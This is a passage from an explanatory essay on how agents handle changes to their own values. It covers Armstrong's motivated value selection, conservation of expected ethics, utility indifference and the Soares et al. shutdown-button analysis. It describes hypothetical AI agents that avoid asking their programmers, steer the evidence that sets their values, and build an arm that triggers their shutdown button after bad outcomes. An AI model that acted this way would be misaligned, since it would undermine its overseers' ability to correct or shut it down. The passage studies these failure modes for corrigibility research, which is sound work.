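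A limit therefore has to be easier to keep than the ones that might replace it, so it matters to choose a natural dividing line. The post gives the example of someone who plans to stop playing a computer game at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes always seem worth it. But 12:10 is no easier to defend than 12:20, so the real choice is between stopping at midnight and playing until sunrise. The player can use that thought to turn off the computer if they had it before midnight.

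A limit also protects the first set of values whether or not they are good. In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner tentatively distinguishes good changes from bad by comparing a person who follows their preferences about preferences to water running downhill. The water may settle in a nearby lake, where the person is still recognisable, or reach an ocean, where nothing of the starting point remains. In the music example, 8 is an ocean, because listeners end up there whatever taste they start with.

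Agreement on a result can be a reason to trust it, but the listener at 0 would reject this one before setting out. Steiner adds that the picture may fail when a single decision changes someone's values abruptly, since distant values may then be only one step away.

### Steering what one will learn

Agents that let later evidence settle their values may try to influence that evidence. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls this motivated value selection and explains it with an example borrowed from an Eddie Izzard sketch. An AI thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which it should value.

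If the agent asks, it will follow the answer. By its present half-and-half values, one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Its mistake is to judge what it will do after the answer by the values it had before the answer. If it uses the values it will have in each case, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and it asks.

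But suppose it can already guess that the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth only 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. If cakes were the easier thing to make, it would give up other things for the chance to ask.

A listener who is equally unsure about songs and quartets could do the same by choosing a teacher. Suppose they know that a conservatory teacher would leave them 90% sure of quartets, and a folk singer would leave them 90% sure of songs. If they pick the teacher whose answer they would like to hear, they are choosing their values, even though they describe the choice as learning.

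Armstrong's first remedy is a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each set of values later must equal the probability it gives them now. Either teacher may change the listener's mind, but the listener mustn't be able to predict which way. If the listener is certain that the conservatory will leave them 90% sure of quartets, either they should be 90% sure already or the lessons aren't good evidence.

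This still leaves a loophole. Suppose the AI can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. It expects a value of 1.5. Hearing from a reliable source that the right thing is the harder one to make would lower this to 1, so the AI will avoid hearing it. Yet the news would leave cakes and deaths each at a probability of 0.5 until the AI learns which is harder to make. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact the agent might learn. He says it isn't clear how to build an agent that satisfies this, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

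### Making the agent indifferent

Armstrong's second remedy is to compensate the agent so that it doesn't care whether its values change. Suppose it now has utility function u, and a signal will change this to v. The signal passes through a random process that has a tiny chance of blocking it for good. When the signal gets through, the agent's utility becomes

v − (expected v, given the change) + (expected u, if the signal had been blocked)

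For the listener moving from s to c, this is u_c − 9 + 6. They expect 9 from a life of quartets, so their expected total is 6, the same as if they stayed with s. They gain nothing by seeking out or avoiding the lessons, and afterwards they live entirely by the tastes of c. The pill also comes to 10 − 10 + 6 = 6. Because the agent subtracts whatever it expects the new values to provide, the pill loses its appeal without a penalty or a common scale.

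Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three things we should want from a switch between two utility functions. The agent shouldn't want to prevent the switch, it shouldn't want to cause it, and it should want to keep the switch working. Compensation is meant to achieve the first two. Soares, Armstrong and two others studied the case where the switch is a button that shuts the agent down, and found that compensation doesn't achieve the third. In their version, the agent accepts any gain by its present values, however small, even if the agent can then no longer be shut down properly.

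A listener who expects to move to c next year would do something similar. Suppose they can sell next year's concert subscription and spend the money on songs. This raises the value of the simple-music life from 6 to 6.1 and lowers that of the life they will lead in c from 9 to 3. After the change they expect 3 − 3 + 6.1 = 6.1, so they sell. Armstrong accepts that an indifferent agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. He calls this a feature of the set-up, though perhaps an undesirable one.

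The agent also behaves as if the change will never come. If the listener can hear a favourite singer this year for a gain of 1 or next year for a gain of 2, they will wait, and by next year they will no longer care. They would accept a bet that pays a penny if they stay in s and costs them their savings if they move, even when they are almost certain to move.

In the version that Soares and colleagues examine, an agent can gain by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad news. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, an average of 5. It could build an arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average utility when it isn't pressed is 10. The compensation for a press is based on that average, so the agent expects 10 whichever way the coin lands, and it builds the arm.

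Armstrong's version prevents this by randomly blocking the signal, because after tails the agent receives only what it would have got with tails and a blocked signal, which is 0. A discussion below the follow-up post *Double indifference is better indifference* works through a similar case and reaches the same conclusion.

The post itself is about another weakness, which is that the compensation depends on the agent's own estimates. If the listener could convince themselves just before the change that quartets would be worth only 5, they would subtract 5 instead of 9 and end up with 9 − 5 + 6 = 10. The post proposes a second layer of compensation, calculated with the estimates the agent had before it tampered with them. The second layer isn't necessary if the agent can't predict which way a new method of estimation would shift its results, which is much the same condition that Armstrong placed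 on learning values.

Other designs are meant to make the agent keep the switch working. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent with an incentive not to build successors whose reward functions would lead them to act differently, and to stop anything else from corrupting its own reward function. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) instead limits which actions an agent may choose while it learns what to value from a reward signal.

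Another drawback of perfect indifference is that it gives the listener no reason to pay for lessons. Armstrong says that one can add a preference for learning, which will upset the balance by an amount we can calculate. For example, a bonus of 1 for the tastes of c would make it worth giving up as much as 1 for the lessons, and also as much as 1 to influence whoever decides whether the listener gets them.
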